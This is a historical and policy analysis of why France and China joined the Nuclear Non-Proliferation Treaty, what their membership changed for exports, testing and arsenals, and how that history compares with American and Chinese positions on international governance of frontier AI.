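China's isolation was more serious than France's. The G7 countries had imposed sanctions after the killings of June 1989, and no G7 leader visited Beijing until Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, came in August 1991. Kaifu believed that the world could no longer leave China out of regional and global affairs. Jiang Zemin, the Communist Party's general secretary, praised him for trying to persuade the G7 to ease the sanctions.

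China used its NPT announcement to reward Kaifu. The two governments had reportedly worked out the announcement before he arrived, so that Li could respond as soon as Kaifu raised the subject. Jiang later told Kaifu that the timing was an expression of trust in him. Jiang's remark is direct evidence of why China made the announcement that day. It is weaker evidence of why China had decided to join, since a government can make a decision for one reason and time the announcement for another.

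The announcement was also part of a wider effort by China to improve relations with its neighbours, which Li told Kaifu was deliberate. On the same day, China and Vietnam issued a joint statement after years of hostility. China and Japan also agreed that the Japanese emperor would visit in 1992. Joining the NPT was useful to a government trying to recover its standing, and it helped its relations with Washington as well as Tokyo. The White House welcomed China's decision as something it had long sought. When China's legislature approved accession in December, the Los Angeles Times described the vote as a major step towards satisfying Western demands for cooperation on arms control.

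China's nuclear exports had made those demands more pressing. Its Algerian reactor project came to light in April 1991. The next month, Smith and Thiobaud discussed the size of the reactor's cooling towers, though they recognised that Algeria's climate and differences in technology might explain the design. Joining the NPT let China answer suspicions about its exports with a legal commitment.

But isolation did not make China agree to everything. During the same visit Li doubted that a Japanese proposal for a UN register of arms transfers was practical, and warned that big countries might use it to control smaller ones. Jiang refused to limit Chinese arms sales, which he said were much smaller than those of other military powers. He quoted a proverb about magistrates who may burn down houses while common people may not even light lamps. China agreed to join the NPT, whose rules Li claimed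 it already followed, but resisted new limits on conventional arms sales. The need to repair its reputation therefore seems to have swayed China most where it thought it had little to give up.

### Whether France's announcement moved China

France's decision left China as the only permanent member of the Security Council outside the NPT. American newspapers pointed this out at once. *Nonproliferation Treaty Crucial in Post-Cold-War World*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor on 11 June, expressed hope that other holdouts would follow France. China announced its own decision 68 days after Mitterrand announced France's.

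There are good reasons to suspect a connection between the two announcements. For two decades China had been able to point out that France, a nuclear power and a Western democracy, also rejected the treaty. After France's announcement on 3 June, the other countries still outside it were mainly ones such as India, Israel and Pakistan. France also invited the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to Paris to discuss restraint in arms sales, which was part of Mitterrand's plan. Chinese officials therefore met French ones in the weeks between the two announcements, and Li mentioned to Kaifu that China had attended.

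The available Chinese statements do not confirm that this changed China's position. Li did not mention France in the Japanese record of his talk with Kaifu about the NPT. Sha does not mention France either when explaining the change, although he speaks at length about the superpowers and Deng's opening to the world. The government may have avoided admitting that it was following another country, but Sha spoke freely in 2016 about disagreements that had once been secret. He had little reason to hide French influence if he remembered it as important.

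China may also have been close to joining before June. It had been moving towards the treaty's aims since the mid-1980s, and the United States was pressing it directly. Both countries may therefore have been responding to the same international changes, and France may simply have acted first.

The French announcement may have influenced when China acted, since it made further delay more conspicuous. But the evidence doesn't show that China would have stayed out if France had waited until 1994. To show that, we would need evidence of what the Chinese government intended before 3 June.

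There is no sign that China influenced France's original decision. In January 1992, Dumas mentioned China's announcement when he told parliament that France expected all states to help strengthen the treaty, but France had committed itself to joining seven months earlier.

### Diplomats, specialists and American pressure

Several scholars look for the explanation in how governments responded to changes in the world. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, asked in a 1996 article in *The China Journal* whether Chinese arms control policy had changed through learning or adaptation. Learning here means that officials change their beliefs about what makes the country secure, while adaptation means that they keep their beliefs but change tactics because the rewards and penalties have changed. Johnston thought adaptation explained most of what China had done, and he stressed its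 leaders' concern for their international image.

He also followed the growth of a community of arms control specialists in China. These diplomats, scientists and researchers dealt regularly with foreign experts and could bring new ideas into the government. *A Gradual Convergence* says the Foreign Ministry had little such expertise in the early 1980s, so the community's growth could help explain why joining became easier to imagine by 1991. It explains the timing less well, because growth over a decade does not explain why China decided in August 1991 rather than a year or two earlier or later.

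*Chinese perspectives on nuclear arms control* goes further and treats China's decision to join as proof that discussions with Americans had affected thinking in Beijing. The decision alone cannot prove this, because sanctions, superpower disarmament and China's wish for a better image could have produced the same result. We would need evidence that specialists made arguments they had learned from these discussions and that leaders accepted them. Sha's account of the 1995 extension conference describes a specialist changing his government's position, but there is no comparable account of 1991.

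In his doctoral research, Evan Medeiros gives American policy a larger role. He argues that the United States used economic and political rewards and penalties to persuade China to accept non-proliferation principles, join agreements and keep its promises. In his view, American diplomacy also made Chinese officials more aware of foreign concerns and helped the specialist community develop. He also gives weight to causes inside China and does not treat American pressure as sufficient.

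The events of 1991 fit this argument fairly well. Reginald Bartholomew, a senior State Department official, visited Beijing in June with the major goal of persuading China to sign the NPT, and said publicly that the United States "very much" wanted it to sign. China agreed less than two months later. But the Americans had also asked during talks in the early 1980s, when China badly wanted their reactor technology, and China had refused. American pressure probably worked better in 1991 because China was isolated. China also announced its decision to a Japanese visitor, which let it avoid giving the concession directly to the United States.

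Florent Pouponneau has studied how French officials came to support non-proliferation after years of selling nuclear plants abroad. Mangin's *La France contre la bombe*, a review of Pouponneau's 2015 book, explains that Pouponneau sees the change partly as a contest between the Foreign Ministry and the atomic energy commission. Non-proliferation gave diplomats expertise that the commission lacked and a reason to control its exports, and during the 1970s they used it to reduce the commission's independence.

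The commission's officials changed more slowly. In 1991 the authorities asked them to assess the nuclear activities discovered in Iraq, and they gradually saw that their institution could benefit from supporting non-proliferation. Pouponneau uses this to argue that officials can adopt an international rule for tactical reasons before they believe in it. The work on Iraq began after the war and changed attitudes gradually, so it can hardly have produced a decision by 3 June. It better explains why France became stricter in later years.

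Pouponneau's case studies cover 1974 to 1981 and 2002 to 2009. They do not include the decision to join the NPT, so his book is not evidence that diplomats defeated the commission in the spring of 1991. His research does show that the diplomats had gained influence long before 1991, and the commission may have been less able to resist by then, but it is not known whether it tried.

Pouponneau also argues that France first rejected and later promoted non-proliferation for a similar purpose, to counterbalance American power. This helps explain Mitterrand's plan, which offered a global alternative to Bush's proposal for one region. But if both rejection and support could serve that purpose, it cannot by itself explain why France switched. Explaining the switch also requires the changes of 1989 to 1991, which made France more influential inside the treaty than outside it.

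### Archives that could settle the question

The explanation with the strongest evidence is France's isolation in Europe, because that evidence comes from both before and after the announcement. China's wish to end its own isolation best fits the timing of its decision, but historians know much more about how China presented the decision than about how it made it. Government papers from the spring and summer of 1991 could confirm or overturn both conclusions.

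The most valuable French records would be Mitterrand's presidential papers and the Foreign Ministry's files from April to June. They might show who wanted to wait until 1994, what changed after 8 May, and whether officials discussed Germany or the 1995 conference. The files of the French embassy in London could help clarify the exchanges between Smith and Thiobaud. They are in the diplomatic archives at Nantes. The catalogue, Ministère des Affaires étrangères' *Archives rapatriées de l'ambassade de France à Londres* (2016), lists 436 items covering mainly 1980 to 1993. The full British records would also be useful, since a short summary can leave out the reasons behind an official's remark.

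Settling whether France's announcement mattered in Beijing would require Chinese records, and very few are open. Apart from state media, the only Chinese source the Wilson Center found on Kaifu's visit was one entry in Li Peng's published diary. The most promising substitute is the Japanese Foreign Ministry's release of about 460 pages on the visit, which includes planning papers and records of the talks. If Chinese officials told Japan before 3 June that they intended to join, France's announcement cannot have caused the decision.

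British and American files may contain other clues. A minister told Parliament that John Major, the British prime minister, had discussed China's decision with Li in Beijing in September 1991, but did not reveal what Li had said (Hansard 1991). American records of Bartholomew's talks in June could show how China responded about two weeks after France's announcement left it the only one of the five nuclear powers not committed to joining the treaty.

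## What their absence cost and what membership changed

Supporters of the NPT wanted France and China to join for two reasons. The two countries' absence might harm the treaty, either because they were free to build and test nuclear weapons or because other countries could use them as an excuse not to join. Membership might also change how France and China behaved.

### Warheads and tests before 1992

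France and China each had about 35 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature. By the time they joined, France had about 540 and China about 230.

| | France | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in 1968 | about 36 | about 35 |
| Warheads in 1992 | about 540 | about 230 |
| Warheads in January 2026 | about 290 | about 620 |
| Nuclear tests before July 1968 | 26 | 7 |
| Tests from July 1968 until accession | 178 | 29 |
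| Tests after accession | 6 | 9 |

The older warhead figures are historical estimates from the Nuclear Notebook, a series in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, provides the latest ones. The Chinese figures are less certain than the French because China has never published the size of its arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists once reported that the arsenal was only about half as large as researchers had believed.

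Membership would probably not have lowered any of these numbers, since the treaty limits neither arsenals nor tests. The nuclear powers that belonged to it showed little restraint. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 12,000 warheads in 1970 to about 40,000 in 1986, and the United States and the Soviet Union together carried out roughly 800 tests after the treaty took effect.

Inside the treaty, France and China would have faced criticism at the review conferences every five years. This might have slowed them, though it did little to slow the three nuclear-weapon states that were already members. The 1990 conference ended without a final declaration because of a Mexican-led dispute over testing, and all three tested again afterwards.

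Joining the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests would have made more difference than joining the NPT. France tested above ground until 1974 and China until 1980, years after the members of that treaty had stopped. The fallout from those tests was a harm of staying out of arms control, but the NPT would not have prevented it.

The most serious damage came from exports. As a member, China could not legally have helped Pakistan's weapons programme or sold nuclear material without inspections. Its conduct after 1992 suggests it might have broken these rules anyway, but other governments could then have complained of a breach of law rather than a broken promise. French membership would have changed less, because the treaty allowed most of what France sold in the 1970s.

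### Whether other holdouts used them as cover

Until 1992, India, Israel and Pakistan could point out that two recognised nuclear powers also refused the treaty. India in particular shared the French and Chinese complaint that the treaty discriminated between countries. None of the three joined after France and China did, and India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. This suggests that the French and Chinese example had not been an important reason for them to stay out.

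India's explanation for its 1998 tests helps to show why. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Bill Clinton about China, without naming it, as a nuclear-armed neighbour that had attacked India in 1962 and had since helped Pakistan to get the bomb. He was complaining about both China's weapons and its exports. Joining the treaty did nothing about China's weapons, and it confirmed China's legal status as a nuclear-weapon state, which India could not have.

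Several other holdouts joined in the following years, including Algeria and Argentina in 1995, Brazil in 1998 and Cuba in 2002, but they had their own reasons. Argentina and Brazil, for example, had ended their nuclear rivalry and agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities. South Africa had dismantled its weapons before it joined in July 1991, so France's announcement a month earlier cannot have prompted it to give them up.

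France and China may have helped a little in persuading former Soviet republics to renounce nuclear weapons. Ukraine wanted security assurances before it gave up the warheads on its soil. China gave it a formal one in December 1994, the month Ukraine joined the treaty, and gave Kazakhstan one in February 1995, according to the Chinese Government's *National Report of the People's Republic of China* (1995). France gave Ukraine a similar assurance. Both countries could have given these assurances from outside the treaty, but it would have been awkward to reward Ukraine for accepting obligations under a treaty they rejected.

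Cabanel, reporting to the French Senate in 1992, thought new members made the treaty's standards more credible because more states had accepted them. He also thought that any system based on free consent would leave some countries, such as India and Pakistan, outside. This seems about right, since the absence of France and China made the treaty easier to criticise, but there is little evidence that it kept any other country out.

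### Nuclear exports after 1991

The full-scope safeguards rule that France adopted in September 1991 cost it business with countries outside the treaty. Mitterrand had agreed on a visit to Islamabad in February 1990 to let Pakistan buy a French power reactor. France dropped the sale because Pakistan would not open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. France also stopped supplying enriched uranium to the Indian power station at Tarapur when the contract ran out in 1993.

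China took over both customers. On 31 December 1991, two days after its legislature approved accession to the NPT, it agreed to build a 300-megawatt reactor for Pakistan at Chashma. In 1995 it began supplying fuel to India's Tarapur plant. These deals were legal under the looser reading of Article III, since IAEA inspectors had access to the reactors and the fuel. France's restraint therefore deprived India and Pakistan of little, and NPT membership did not stop China from taking business that France had given up.

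France adopted full-scope safeguards eleven months before it acceded to the treaty, so the treaty did not impose them. The two decisions probably had common causes, mainly the Gulf War and France's wish to act with other European governments.

China told the 1995 extension conference that it had strict export controls. Only companies chosen by the government could export nuclear goods, and officials examined each application. In November 1991 China had promised the IAEA to report its larger exports and imports of nuclear material, and in July 1993 it extended the promise to all nuclear material and to exports of nuclear equipment. Its report to the conference listed research reactors for Algeria, Ghana, Iran, Pakistan and Syria, including the Algerian reactor it had kept secret until 1991.

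The same report claimed that China had "never exported such sensitive technologies or equipment" as those for enriching uranium. In February 1996 American newspapers reported that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which go into centrifuge bearings. The buyer was the laboratory that ran the uninspected enrichment plant at Kahuta. The sale, made after China had joined the treaty, was worth only about $70,000, but it appeared to break Articles I and III.

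The treaty has no penalty for such a breach. Cabanel had warned in 1992 that it provided no sanctions against countries that acquired forbidden technology or those that supplied it. American law did provide sanctions, and the US government suspended new export financing for China while it considered whether to impose them. Chinese leaders replied that they had not known about the sale. In May 1996 China promised publicly not to assist nuclear facilities that were not under inspection, and the United States imposed no sanctions.

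China then began writing its promises into law. In September 1997 it issued regulations on nuclear exports, and in June 1998 it added rules on dual-use goods, which have both civil and nuclear uses. In October 1997 it joined the Zangger Committee, a group of NPT suppliers that keeps a common list of controlled items. China's agreement with the United States on civil nuclear cooperation, which Congress had held up since 1985, took effect in March 1998.

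American pressure explains the timing of these changes better than NPT membership does. China had been a party for more than five years before it issued the regulations, and it issued them when a large reward was within reach. Membership still helped. In 1985 American officials had only an oral understanding with China about Pakistan, which the Chinese refused to sign. In 1996 they could accuse China of breaking a treaty, and China answered publicly.

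Both countries later made exceptions to the requirement for full-scope safeguards. China accepted the requirement when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, but then built more reactors at Chashma, arguing that its earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. In September 2008 the group exempted India, with French support, and France signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India the same month.

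### The 1995 extension conference

France and China took part as members in the 1995 conference that decided the treaty's future. France, like the United States, Britain and Russia, had made indefinite extension a major goal of its foreign policy, according to ACRONYM's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), an assessment written four months later. China, which had not, called for a convention to abolish nuclear weapons and accepted indefinite extension only late in the process.

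The conference extended the treaty indefinitely on 11 May without a vote, and 174 of the 178 parties took part without formally opposing the decision. To get this result, the nuclear-weapon states had to accept principles on non-proliferation and disarmament and a stronger review process. ACRONYM judged that, without these concessions, perhaps a third of the parties would have refused to accept indefinite extension.

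One of the principles set a target date of 1996 for a complete ban on nuclear tests. France agreed only under heavy pressure, and Mexico's persistence did much to secure the date. This is probably the best example of membership drawing a concession from France. If France had stayed outside the treaty, it would have had no stake in a deal to extend it and no need to make concessions for one. China gave up less, because it had already announced in October 1993 that it would work to conclude a test ban by 1996.

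France and China got a concession on testing in return. Mexico wanted the nuclear-weapon states to stop testing until the ban took effect, but the two countries had this weakened to a promise to "exercise utmost restraint". Senior British officials later said that everyone at the conference had understood the phrase to mean that China would keep testing and that France might resume.

Another principle made full-scope safeguards a condition of new supply agreements. France already followed this rule, so it lost nothing, but China had now endorsed in principle a stricter standard than its own. ACRONYM noted at the time that suppliers might avoid the rule by claiming a deal was already in place, and gave China's links with Pakistan as an example. China made this argument about Chashma some fifteen years later.

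All five nuclear-weapon states also weakened a South African proposal to put material from dismantled warheads under IAEA safeguards once it passed to civilian use. The final text asked for this only "as soon as practicable" and under voluntary agreements. In weakening the proposal, France and China acted much like the countries whose privileges they had once condemned.

### The end of nuclear testing

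Mitterrand suspended French nuclear tests on 8 April 1992, before France had joined the NPT, which did not require a suspension. France had already reduced its tests from eight a year to six in 1990, and had traditionally held that tests could end only when general disarmament had made deterrence unnecessary. Cabanel doubted that the suspension fitted French doctrine and complained that the president had bypassed the usual decision-making process. He also wanted money for computer simulations that might one day replace tests.

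Mitterrand hoped to draw the other nuclear powers into a pause in testing. Russia was already observing one, and the United States stopped testing that autumn, but China continued. On 21 May 1992, ten weeks after joining the NPT, it carried out its largest underground test, with an estimated yield of 660 to 1,000 kilotons, according to the reference article *China and weapons of mass destruction*. It tested again on 5 October 1993 and declared its support for a test ban the same day.

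Extending the NPT did not slow either programme. China tested on 15 May 1995, three days after the conference closed. On 13 June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series of up to eight tests in the South Pacific. France carried out six between September 1995 and January 1996, despite protests around the world, and then ended its testing permanently. China tested three more times, the last on 29 July 1996, and stopped the next day.

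Both countries answered the criticism by saying they had carried out only the tests they needed. China added, correctly, that the superpowers had tested far more often. But the final tests had practical uses. France wanted to confirm the design of a new submarine warhead and collect data for simulations. China's tests in the 1990s helped it develop the warhead that now arms its DF-31 long-range missiles, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

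France and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. If they had signed while they still needed to test, it would have required much more of them than the NPT had. China had negotiated hard over the terms. It worried that other countries might abuse on-site inspections, and it insisted that every state able to carry out a nuclear test join before the treaty took full effect, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University.

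China also tried to keep a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for uses such as large earthworks. It reportedly supported this demand by quoting declarations from NPT conferences held before it joined, which had affirmed the unused Article V. Membership had thus given China an argument for fewer limits, as well as obliging it to accept more. China gave up the demand in June 1996 in exchange for a clause that let a later conference reconsider the matter.

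According to CISAC, China signed because it wanted a peaceful environment for economic growth, wanted to follow the international trend, and already had an effective nuclear force for self-defence. The account is generous to Beijing, but the last reason fits the timing well. France had also got what it needed from its tests before it signed. The NPT conference had helped set the deadline, and both governments used the time before it to finish their work.

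The test ban has still not entered into force thirty years after it opened for signature, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. France and China both signed on the first day. France ratified in 1998, but China and the United States have not, and India refused even to sign. The NPT had a much lower threshold and took effect in less than two years without France or China.

Neither country has openly tested since 1996. In February 2026, however, an American official accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and preparing for larger ones. China called this groundless. The test ban organisation's sensors had detected two seismic events near China's test site that day, both too weak to identify. A Norwegian monitoring centre said the data could also fit a small earthquake. Kristensen and colleagues report extensive new construction at the site but conclude that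 it does not prove China is planning to test.

### Arsenals since accession

Since 1992, France's arsenal has shrunk and China's has grown. France retired its land-based missiles in the 1990s and cut its stockpile by almost half. It had built the largest part of its arsenal against the Soviet Union, so the end of the Cold War is enough to explain the cuts, even without the NPT.

On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said he had ordered more nuclear warheads and that France would no longer disclose the size of its stockpile, according to Anews' *Macron orders increase in nuclear warheads* (2026). He denied that this meant joining an arms race. The increase will be France's first since 1992, according to *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. Kristensen and Korda add that France plans two more squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft by 2035.

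Macron also offered Germany, Poland and several other European countries closer cooperation, which may include joint exercises and visits to strategic sites. But he ruled out sharing the final decision to use the weapons, or its planning and execution. France had long insisted on sole control for its own reasons, but keeping it also makes the plan consistent with Article I, which bans transferring control of nuclear weapons.

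China kept a small arsenal for almost three decades after it joined. In 2020 the US Defense Department still estimated its warheads in the low 200s. By early 2026 the arsenal had reached about 620 warheads, and China had built some 320 silos for long-range missiles in three new fields. The department expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Its forecasts deserve some caution, since a 1984 American intelligence study predicted that China would have more than 800 by 1994. Even so, Kristensen and colleagues believe China has the fastest-growing arsenal of the nine nuclear-armed states.

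Official Chinese policy has barely changed in the meantime. In 1995 China told the extension conference that it kept its arsenal "to a minimum level" and took no part in the arms race. It repeated those claims in 2025, along with its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. It has never said how many weapons it considers the minimum. It has also become less open about its nuclear material, and since 2017 it has not sent the IAEA its voluntary reports on separated plutonium.

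According to Semafor, Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, argues that Beijing expanded its arsenal mainly because it believed that appearing weak was encouraging American assertiveness. If he is right, the NPT had no influence on the decision. Neither the French nor the Chinese expansion clearly breaks the treaty, because Article VI sets no limit on the size of arsenals.

Other members can object at the review conferences, but these have lost much of their force. The eleventh conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The main obstacle was a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference president said that no single state had blocked agreement.

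French and Chinese conduct was still on the agenda. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) quotes a French analyst as saying that the diluted draft still covered growing arsenals and the risk of new tests by Russia, China and the United States. The conference did not adopt even this mild draft. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) that support for the treaty was strong in words, but that inaction and intransigence by the major powers were cracking its foundations.

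### Defenders of the treaty, or members on their own terms

People who think membership changed France and China can point to what both did afterwards. Three years after joining, France campaigned to make the treaty permanent. China, which had called the treaty a fraud in 1968, accepted its permanent extension, wrote export controls into law and, from 2003, hosted talks on ending North Korea's nuclear programme. Both countries helped negotiate the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Members have an interest in holding others to the treaty, and officials who defend an agreement for years may come to believe in it.

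Others would say that membership bound France and China only where they had already decided to change. France adopted its export rule and suspended its nuclear tests before it joined, and it resumed testing afterwards. Both countries signed the test ban after they had finished testing. Both are now adding warheads, and they can be enthusiastic about restraining North Korea and Iran without giving up any weapons of their own.

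The second view fits France very well. The main exception is the 1996 date for the test ban, which France accepted to secure the NPT's extension. The view also fits China's tests and arsenal, but it is less convincing on Chinese exports. The ring magnet sale suggests that in 1992 China had not yet fully decided to stop helping Pakistan, or at least could not control its own companies. China tightened its rules after joining, when the United States caught it in an apparent breach and had something to offer. American pressure gave China a reason to meet the standard it had formally accepted in the treaty.

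Membership had this effect on exports because the obligation was fairly specific. It was clear whether inspectors had access to Kahuta, and other governments could discover a shipment of magnets and object to it. Nobody can show in the same way that France or China has failed to negotiate in good faith, so the duty to pursue disarmament has restrained neither of them.

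## Which AI powers resist binding limits and on what grounds

No treaty sets obligations for frontier AI as specific as the NPT's rules on exports and inspections. The United States government rejects international control of AI. The Chinese government says it wants international governance, but it has not offered to limit its own most capable systems. Whether the two governments are holdouts, as France and China once were with the NPT, depends on what other countries have asked them to accept.

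### The summit declarations of Paris and New Delhi

In February 2025, 58 countries at a summit in Paris signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI. The United States and Britain did not sign, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The signatories wanted a "global dialogue" on AI governance and warned against "market concentration", a phrase that was probably unwelcome in the United States, which has the largest AI companies. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Vice President J.D. Vance had used the Paris summit to turn the discussion from safety to opportunity.

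The American government thought that such texts did too much, but Britain refused partly for the opposite reason. The British government said that the declaration was not clear enough about how global governance would work in practice and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

A year later, all the main AI states endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi. The declaration had 88 supporters when it came out, according to Fortune (2026), and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 90 countries and two international organisations.

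| Country | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Did not sign | Endorsed |
| China | Signed | Endorsed |
| Britain | Did not sign | Endorsed |
| France | Signed | Endorsed |
| India | Signed | Endorsed |

Brookings considered the American endorsement noteworthy after the refusal in Paris. The wording of the text explains much of the endorsement. The drafters used the word "voluntary" ten times, promised to respect national sovereignty and wrote mainly about wider access to AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) pointed out that the governments made no concrete commitments. India, the host, had its own reasons to prefer such a text, since it wanted affordable AI for developing countries and limits on the most capable systems would not have provided that.

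### American objections to international control

Kratsios said at a Security Council meeting in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international organisations to put AI under central control or worldwide rules (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). The American delegation argued that the UN was the wrong place to manage the technology and that countries should control their own AI policies (Digital Watch, *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*).

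Kratsios gave fuller reasons in New Delhi, where he said that AI governance had to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He described some international efforts as purely symbolic and others as a sacrifice of national self-determination. He also said that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies from competition, keeps developing countries out of the AI economy and gives governments an excuse for central control that could become tyrannical.

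He also compared AI with nuclear power, whose potential he thought had gone unrealised for decades because of fear. He was talking about civil energy and did not mention nuclear weapons or the NPT.

Kratsios did want some regulation, in the form of a national framework to protect children, intellectual property and workers, and to prevent censorship. None of these aims concerns how capable a frontier system may become. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the companies largely police themselves, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It puts no international obligation on the United States.

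Trump repeated the general position at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, and that he called it almost completely good but in need of careful watching. Some American politicians disagree strongly. That month Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence.

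### China's proposals and its complaint about chips

China presents itself as a supporter of global AI governance. In October 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for discussing an international AI institution at the UN. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

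These proposals are mostly about cooperation and access, but Chinese leaders have also spoken about risk. At the White House in September 2026, President Xi Jinping said China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, as Financial Express' *US-China talks* reported. Almost any government could accept that aim, and it does not commit China to stop building anything.

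China mainly objects to American export controls on the advanced chips that companies need to train and run frontier systems. In its 2023 initiative, the government opposed technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. Xi told Trump in September 2026 that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*.

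On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met again, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the most advanced chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. He added that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

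The American government therefore supports limits on frontier AI when they apply to China. It imposes them through its own law, without asking for China's consent or accepting similar limits itself.

### The US-China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a specialist assessment of the visit, describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the first talks took place in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

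Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government wrote "AI" and "in November 2026".

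On the eve of his trip to China, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said the countries should have no illusions about their differences and would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported.

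Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement issued after the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese news agency's account, as summarised in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

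BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but the accounts from Bessent and the Chinese agency do not clearly confirm it. It is also unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue that month. The best-documented result of the November exchange is therefore an oral understanding about military use.

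The scope of even that understanding is unclear. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, then made the much narrower promise that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Xi and President Joe Biden had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding seems to cover more situations, but it does not limit the development of frontier AI.

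### Whether they have delayed a treaty

Nobody has offered the United States and China a system of binding limits on frontier AI, so it would be misleading to say they have refused to join one. France and China, by contrast, had a finished treaty to accept or reject in 1968. The AI summit texts from Paris and New Delhi had no legal force. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it under Biden. That convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit the capabilities of AI systems or the computing power behind them.

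The United States refused to sign the declaration in Paris, but its refusal had little effect. Although the declaration lacked the most important AI state, 58 other countries still adopted it.

Blocking a text, unlike refusing to sign it, stops other countries from going ahead. The United States and China could each veto a binding Security Council decision on AI, but they have not needed to. The American government may have discouraged other countries from drafting a treaty by announcing that it would reject one. The mild wording of the New Delhi declaration, a year after the Americans refused to sign in Paris, is consistent with this. But it is weak evidence, because India had its own reasons to prefer that wording and there is no sign that it dropped a proposal for binding limits to win American support.

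There is even less reason to accuse China of causing delay, since it signed both declarations and proposed a new organisation. But China has given up little by supporting governance so far, because nobody has asked it to accept inspections or a limit on its largest systems. It also called for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons in the 1960s, when no such agreement was on offer and its own arsenal was growing.

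### The arguments of 1968 and today's arguments

France and China complained that the NPT discriminated between countries, although it placed both of them in the favoured group. China's complaint about chips is more direct, because the American rules put China itself at a disadvantage. The closest precedent is the McMahon Act, the American law that kept nuclear help from France. In both cases the United States withheld technology under its own law, and the excluded country set out to develop the technology itself. But China's complaint has much less force as an objection to an international agreement, which could apply the same limits to China and the United States.

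The American government also makes an argument about discrimination. Kratsios warned that a focus on safety would isolate developing countries, and boasted that Trump had repealed an export rule that put partners such as India in a "second tier". France had also spoken up for less powerful countries, and both governments had their own interests in doing so. France wanted to resist the two superpowers, and Kratsios was in New Delhi to promote a programme for exporting American AI.

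Fortune reported that many people at the New Delhi summit hoped middle powers could keep the benefits of AI from going mostly to a few American and Chinese companies. This closely resembles the charge of monopoly made against the superpowers in 1968, but China is now one of the two countries it concerns. China's own use of the argument is justified for advanced chips, because American rules limit what it can buy. The argument is less convincing for AI as a whole, since the Chinese Foreign Ministry itself describes China and the United States as the "two leading AI powers".

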